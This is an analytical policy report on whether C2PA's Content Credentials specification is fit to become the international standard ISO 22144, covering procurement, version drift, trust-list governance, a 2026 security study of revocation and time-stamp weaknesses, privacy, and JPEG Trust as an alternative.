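The most prominent government document to mention ISO 22144 is guidance on Content Credentials from the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts. It came out on 30 January 2025, while national bodies were still voting. NSA (2025) said ISO was fast-tracking the specification, which would "likely be officially recognized soon as a global standard".

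To support that prediction, the agencies cited a report on synthetic content by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a comment on that report by Andrew Jenks, then C2PA's chair. At least part of the evidence for official recognition therefore came from the coalition seeking it. The Australian agency's copy still contains the prediction and has not been updated since publication. Edwards (2025) reported in *NSA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Content Credentials* that the NSA had later removed its press release about the guidance.

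The guidance is not a purchasing rule, and it includes a disclaimer that mentions of products or processes are not US government endorsements. Its practical advice doesn't depend on ISO. The agencies wrote that governments and their service providers could use C2PA's specification because it is freely available, and suggested uses in crime-scene photography, national archives and satellite imagery. They advised organisations to start by preserving metadata, including in files they exchange with suppliers and subcontractors. A government department could already make this a contract term.

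It is unclear whether any public buyer has yet required Content Credentials in a tender. A buyer that wanted to require them could cite C2PA's specification and, under EU or WTO procurement rules, add "or equivalent". It should also give the version. In January 2026 an EU consultation referred to "C2PA TDM Assertions", statements about whether others may use a file for text and data mining. C2PA (2026) replied that its specification contained no such standard assertion. Earlier versions had included one, so the consultation may have relied on an old text. Citing a dated ISO edition would prevent that kind of confusion, but so would citing a C2PA version number, such as 2.3.

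A buyer would depend on C2PA's conformance program, not on ISO, for evidence that a particular camera or program follows the specification. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) expected laws taking effect in 2026 to require widespread use of provenance and related methods. Their Microsoft report, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, which lists Jenks as an author, recommended C2PA's public register for checking whether products and certificate authorities conform. Buyers can already consult the register, whatever happens to ISO 22144.

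## Is the text fit to become an international standard?

The draft that went to national bodies in January 2025 should not be published as it stands. C2PA has since issued three newer versions, and when the vote closed it was still setting up the trust list and conformance program that support the text. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports security weaknesses in a later version, some of them in the rules themselves. Stricter wording could fix most of these weaknesses, so they are more a reason to revise the draft than to abandon the idea of a standard.

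### The draft is three versions old

The draft almost certainly reproduces version 2.1. In August 2024, Parsons and Rosenthol told a World Wide Web Consortium group that a draft of 2.1 had already gone to ISO for the fast track, and that the final 2.1 would replace it before publication (*Content Credentials & the C2PA*, 2024). C2PA dated the final version 20 September 2024, five weeks before ISO opened the project. C2PA's list of changes in 2.1 includes "LOTS of editorial improvements to prepare the document for standardization by ISO".

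Version 2.2 followed in May 2025 and added support for files with several parts, such as Android motion photos, and a standard way to query the repositories that hold lost manifests. Version 2.3, dated December 2025 in C2PA's history, extended Content Credentials to live video, plain text and more audio and video formats. It also let signing software record which version of the specification it followed. Version 2.4 came out in April 2026, and Golaszewski and colleagues say it addressed none of their security concerns.

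A regulator could manage without live video, but other changes would put an ISO text in conflict with C2PA's own. Version 2.1 introduced a "time-stamp manifest" for adding a time-stamp after signing, and version 2.2 replaced it eight months later. Version 2.2 also restricted C2PA's trust list to certificates that carry a new marker for signing claims. A camera maker who followed only the ISO text would not know to ask for the marker, and checking tools might then treat its pictures as coming from an unrecognised signer. Version 2.3 retired older ways of recording edits and source files. Tools should still read them, but signing software is no longer allowed to write them.

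Lawmakers have good reasons to want a fixed text. Companies need to know what they must comply with, and a legislature may not want a private body to change the law by revising a text it publishes online. US federal rules on citing outside documents cover only the edition the government has approved, so later editions have no effect until an agency amends its rule. ISO similarly distinguishes between dated and undated references. In the draft's wording, which ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* repeats, a dated reference means only the edition cited and an undated one means the latest.

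A security specification needs regular updates. C2PA published four versions in the 19 months to April 2026, and a law that cited the first of them would retain that version's faults until ISO revised the standard and the government then updated the citation. Signature algorithms will also need to change. C2PA plans to add ML-DSA, a US government standard designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, once common software libraries support it. A manufacturer bound to an older edition couldn't switch to ML-DSA and still comply.

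ISO could reduce the conflict by publishing a shorter text. It could define the basic structure of a manifest and the way a tool checks it, which change fairly slowly, and refer to C2PA's documents for file formats and labels for edits, which change with almost every release. That would take substantial redrafting, which the fast track was meant to avoid.

### What C2PA would still control

However good the ISO text is, C2PA would still decide which signers count as trusted. It manages the official trust list, which it expects every checking tool to recognise. It also writes the policy for certificate authorities on the list and the security requirements for products. Before issuing a certificate, an authority examines evidence that the camera or program meets those requirements. The certificate records the product's security level.

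Suppose a law required new cameras to follow ISO 22144. A manufacturer could implement every clause and still have its signature go unrecognised by checking tools, because it had not signed C2PA's agreement or had failed C2PA's assessment. C2PA could tighten these requirements without asking ISO or the government that passed the law. Sony, which sells cameras, co-chairs C2PA, so its competitors would have reason to worry even if C2PA had treated everybody fairly so far.

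C2PA responds that the list is open to any certificate authority that meets published requirements. It calls the conformance program "risk-based, transparent and unbiased". Tools can also use other lists, including one from IPTC or a user's own. Similarly, browser makers already decide which certificate authorities to trust on the web, and no ISO standard specifies which ones they must include.

Governments haven't always been content with that arrangement. The EU's 2024 revision of its electronic identity law requires browsers to recognise certain website certificates from authorities that member states supervise. A regulator that cited ISO 22144 could do something similar for cameras. It could use ISO's file format but specify its own trust list or a way to appeal against exclusion. If it cited only the standard, it would leave C2PA to decide who is on the trust list, which matters more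 than the file format.

The national bodies also had little information about the official trust list and the conformance program when they voted. A slide about the list by Parsons and Rosenthol, from when the draft was already with ISO, reads "LOTS of details to work out!" C2PA soft-launched the conformance program in June 2025, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*, two months after the vote closed. ISO would probably have kept the program out of the text anyway, because its drafting rules call for requirements that a manufacturer, a buyer or an independent body can each check, so compliance cannot depend on one organisation's certificate.

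### The security study of April 2026

One of C2PA's stated design goals is to have experts review the design. In September 2025, however, C2PA acknowledged that it had not requested any independent review of its specifications. It pointed to two public reviews, the NIST report on synthetic content and the NSA's guidance on Content Credentials, but neither is a security analysis of the protocol.

Golaszewski and colleagues supplied one a year after the ISO vote. Nine of the eleven authors work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the NSA. The eleventh, Neal Krawetz, runs the forensics company Hacker Factor and has been evaluating C2PA since 2021. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of checking tools and version 0.1 of the conformance program. Their policy summary extends the findings to versions 2.3 and 2.4.

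They judged the system against five goals. C2PA claims two of them: that a conforming tool detects tampering with the signed claim, and that it detects changes to the protected parts of the file. The team added three that it considers essential:

- the signer and the checking tool agree on the time-stamp
- conforming tools with the same specification version and trust lists reach the same result
- a tool detects a change to any part of the file

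The team carried out the first formal analysis of the protocol with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, which works out the essentially different ways an exchange of messages could unfold if an attacker interfered. The team also ran real files through public checking tools and studied pictures from Google's Pixel 10. Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that the phone's camera app had the conformance program's highest security rating.

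The April verdict that C2PA meets none of the five goals depends mostly on revoked certificates. If a tool accepts a key that is known to be compromised, whoever holds the key can sign anything, and the other guarantees fail too. Nobody had broken the signatures themselves. In an announcement two months before the verdict, the UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) still credited C2PA with making statements about provenance tamper-evident, and reported that the formal models showed strong agreement between signer and tool on everything except the time-stamp.

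#### Revoked certificates

A certificate authority revokes a certificate when, for example, somebody has stolen or misused the key. Golaszewski and colleagues found that conforming tools don't have to check whether a certificate has been revoked. They describe how a user got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's conforming tool still reported the signature as valid. Another conforming tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

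C2PA left the check optional out of concern for privacy. It permits only OCSP, in which the tool asks the certificate authority about a particular certificate and so reveals which one it is checking. The authors point out that downloading a full list of revoked certificates would reveal much less, yet C2PA forbids such lists. Their argument is stronger than C2PA's. Let's Encrypt, a large issuer of website certificates, shut down its OCSP service in 2025 in favour of lists, partly for the same privacy reason.

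Seven months before the study, C2PA told earlier critics that it recommended that signers attach proof of the certificate's status to the manifest. This helps honest signers whose certificates later expire, but does little against somebody with a stolen key, who can leave the proof out. The fault is therefore in the specification, and an ISO committee could fix it by requiring the status check and permitting revocation lists.

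#### Time-stamps

The signature protects the claim, and the time-stamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp. The study's formal models showed that an attacker could therefore replace the time-stamp without a tool detecting the change. An honest time-stamping authority only certifies the current time, so a replacement from one could only make a picture look newer than it is. That could still matter to a court or a newsroom trying to establish which of two pictures came first.

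This is a weakness in the design, and checking tools make it worse by displaying the date without warning that it may not be the original. Readers are also likely to mistake the time-stamp for the date of the photograph. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest putting time evidence inside the signed data. Version 2.2 already lets a signer include a claimed signing time there, but this relies on the signer's own clock.

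Credentials can also fail the check later if they lack a time-stamp. A picture from a pilot program run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires election records to be kept for 22 months. The study attributes such failures partly to expired certificates. C2PA already let software add a time-stamp later, so expiry is mainly an implementation failure. Still, a standard meant for archives could reasonably require the time-stamp.

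#### Unprotected parts of the file

C2PA lets signing software leave some parts of a file out of the hash, for example so that a photographer can later remove the location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the location out of the hash. The researchers changed the location, and a conforming checking tool displayed the false one without detecting the change.

Google could have copied the ordinary metadata into the manifest, where, as C2PA notes, the signature would protect it. The specification would still let a later editor delete most such statements, as long as the manifest recorded the deletion. Google instead left the metadata out of the main type of hash, a weaker choice that the specification permits, and the tool presented the result badly. The ISO draft may be stricter on this point than the text companies use now, because C2PA lists this permission as a change in version 2.2.

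#### Tools that disagree

Conforming tools also gave contradictory results for the same image, including on whether AI had generated it. Some of this is bad programming, but the rules also allow two compliant tools to reach different results. Under version 2.3, a tool needs to support only one version of the specification, and C2PA allows it to ignore elements it doesn't support and process the rest.

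The research group had complained that manifests did not record a version. Version 2.3 added a field for it, but signing software may leave the field empty. The group says C2PA adopted some of its suggestions in version 2.3, and Google adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro.

#### The conformance program

Golaszewski and colleagues write that the program certifies products "without technical review or defined requirements". This is overstated for cameras and editing software, because by September 2025 C2PA had published security requirements for products that sign files. The policy summary says more narrowly that the program has no security requirements for tools that check Content Credentials, and that it relies largely on what companies report about themselves. C2PA had said earlier that the program allows for third-party testing, which is weaker than requiring it. The Content Authenticity Initiative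 compares the program to those for Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, but buyers will expect that someone has tested a Wi-Fi certified device.

C2PA does not appear to have answered the study publicly, and its news page listed no reply as of 26 August 2026. In February the research group concluded that the specifications are "not ready for standardization or deployment". This seems right about standardization for the text as written, but it is too sweeping about deployment. A newspaper that signs its own pictures and attaches time-stamps gets some protection today, as long as nobody treats a valid credential as proof in court.

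### Privacy and who makes the rules

A technically sound standard could still compromise the privacy of the people who use it. Kaye and Dixon (2025) reviewed C2PA for the World Privacy Forum, a US research group, in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*. They warned that companies implementing the specification could override C2PA's privacy guidance. They examined how credentials might connect to outside repositories, digital wallets and identity systems, and treated the metadata as a new source of data that others could store and use. They also criticised the trust model. Their review did not cover the conformance program.

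C2PA's main answer on identity is that its core specification records how a file was made but not who made it. C2PA removed the features for identifying people in version 2.0, a year before the ISO draft. A separate group, the Creator Assertions Working Group, now writes an identity extension that anybody can add to a Content Credential. C2PA advises users to consider the privacy implications before adding it. Keeping identity optional protects a photographer who is free to leave it out, but it doesn't help much if an employer, a platform or a government insists on the extension.

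C2PA's other privacy protections are mostly recommendations. It strongly encourages companies to let creators control what a credential includes, but does not require it. Operators of manifest repositories set their own privacy policies. If a file links to a manifest stored elsewhere, fetching it can reveal to the host that somebody is checking the file, and C2PA only recommends that tools look for a local copy. Google designed the Pixel's certificates to prevent anyone from using them to link a user's pictures together, but another manufacturer could allow such linking and still comply. Kaye and Dixon's objection therefore holds, and the ISO committee could meet much of it by turning some of these recommendations into requirements.

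The human rights group WITNESS has pressed similar points from inside the coalition. It trains people to film abuses, and some of those people would be in danger if a video revealed who had recorded it. WITNESS argues that provenance should record how people made a piece of media without requiring their identity, and that signing should remain optional. It also worries that audiences or courts will distrust footage from people who lack the right phone, and that governments will use provenance rules against journalists. C2PA has largely conceded the point on identity by focusing on "the How not the Who", as Parsons and Rosenthol put it.

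C2PA is less reassuring about unsigned footage. It answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, then explains that it doesn't intend to create a two-tier system. It adds that the specification is free to use and that small organisations can implement it, though free access to the specification doesn't give a small developer a certificate that checking tools will trust.

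Both groups also have reason to care who makes the decisions. C2PA says its technical working group is open to all members and decides by consensus, and that the coalition has more than 300 participants. An 11-member steering committee governed the coalition in September 2025, and TikTok has since joined. ISO would add national votes and a formal right to be heard, but a small human rights group may find following an ISO committee no easier than attending C2PA's video calls. ISO's role would cover only the text, so control of the trust list would not change.

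### Could JPEG Trust take its place?

ISO and the IEC published the first part of JPEG Trust, ISO/IEC 21617-1, in January 2025, the same month as the Content Credentials draft. Both use signed metadata and a container format that the JPEG committee had standardised earlier. C2PA added "missing compatibility support for JPEG Trust" in version 2.1, the version that went to ISO.

JPEG Trust adds a way to judge, from those statements, whether a file suits a particular purpose. The draft of its next edition, ISO (2025), is organised around three ideas. *Trust indicators* are pieces of information about a file, a *trust profile* is a set of conditions somebody wants the file to meet, and a *trust report* gives the result of checking the file against the profile. An insurer, for instance, might accept only unedited photographs from a recognised camera, while a magazine might accept colour correction.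 Each would write its own profile and could get a different report on the same picture. This works better than a single "valid" label because the insurer and the magazine have different requirements.

A government that wants an ISO number today could cite JPEG Trust for images, but JPEG Trust has serious gaps as a substitute for ISO 22144. The JPEG committee wrote it mainly for images, whereas C2PA's specification also covers video, audio, PDF files and fonts. C2PA's conformance program tests products against C2PA's own requirements, so a listing there wouldn't prove to a buyer that a camera complies with JPEG Trust. Companies have also built products around Content Credentials, and a law that cited only JPEG Trust could leave them unsure whether those products complied.

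Switching to JPEG Trust would not avoid the problems of timing and security either. ISO's draft of the next edition of JPEG Trust is dated 8 August 2025, seven months after the first edition came out. Golaszewski and colleagues did not analyse JPEG Trust, but its similarity to Content Credentials is a reason to test it for the same weaknesses before making it compulsory.

Anyone citing JPEG Trust should check the number, because some web pages, including imgkey's overview of C2PA, wrongly call it "ISO 22144". A tender with the same mistake would require suppliers to comply with an unpublished draft of a different specification.
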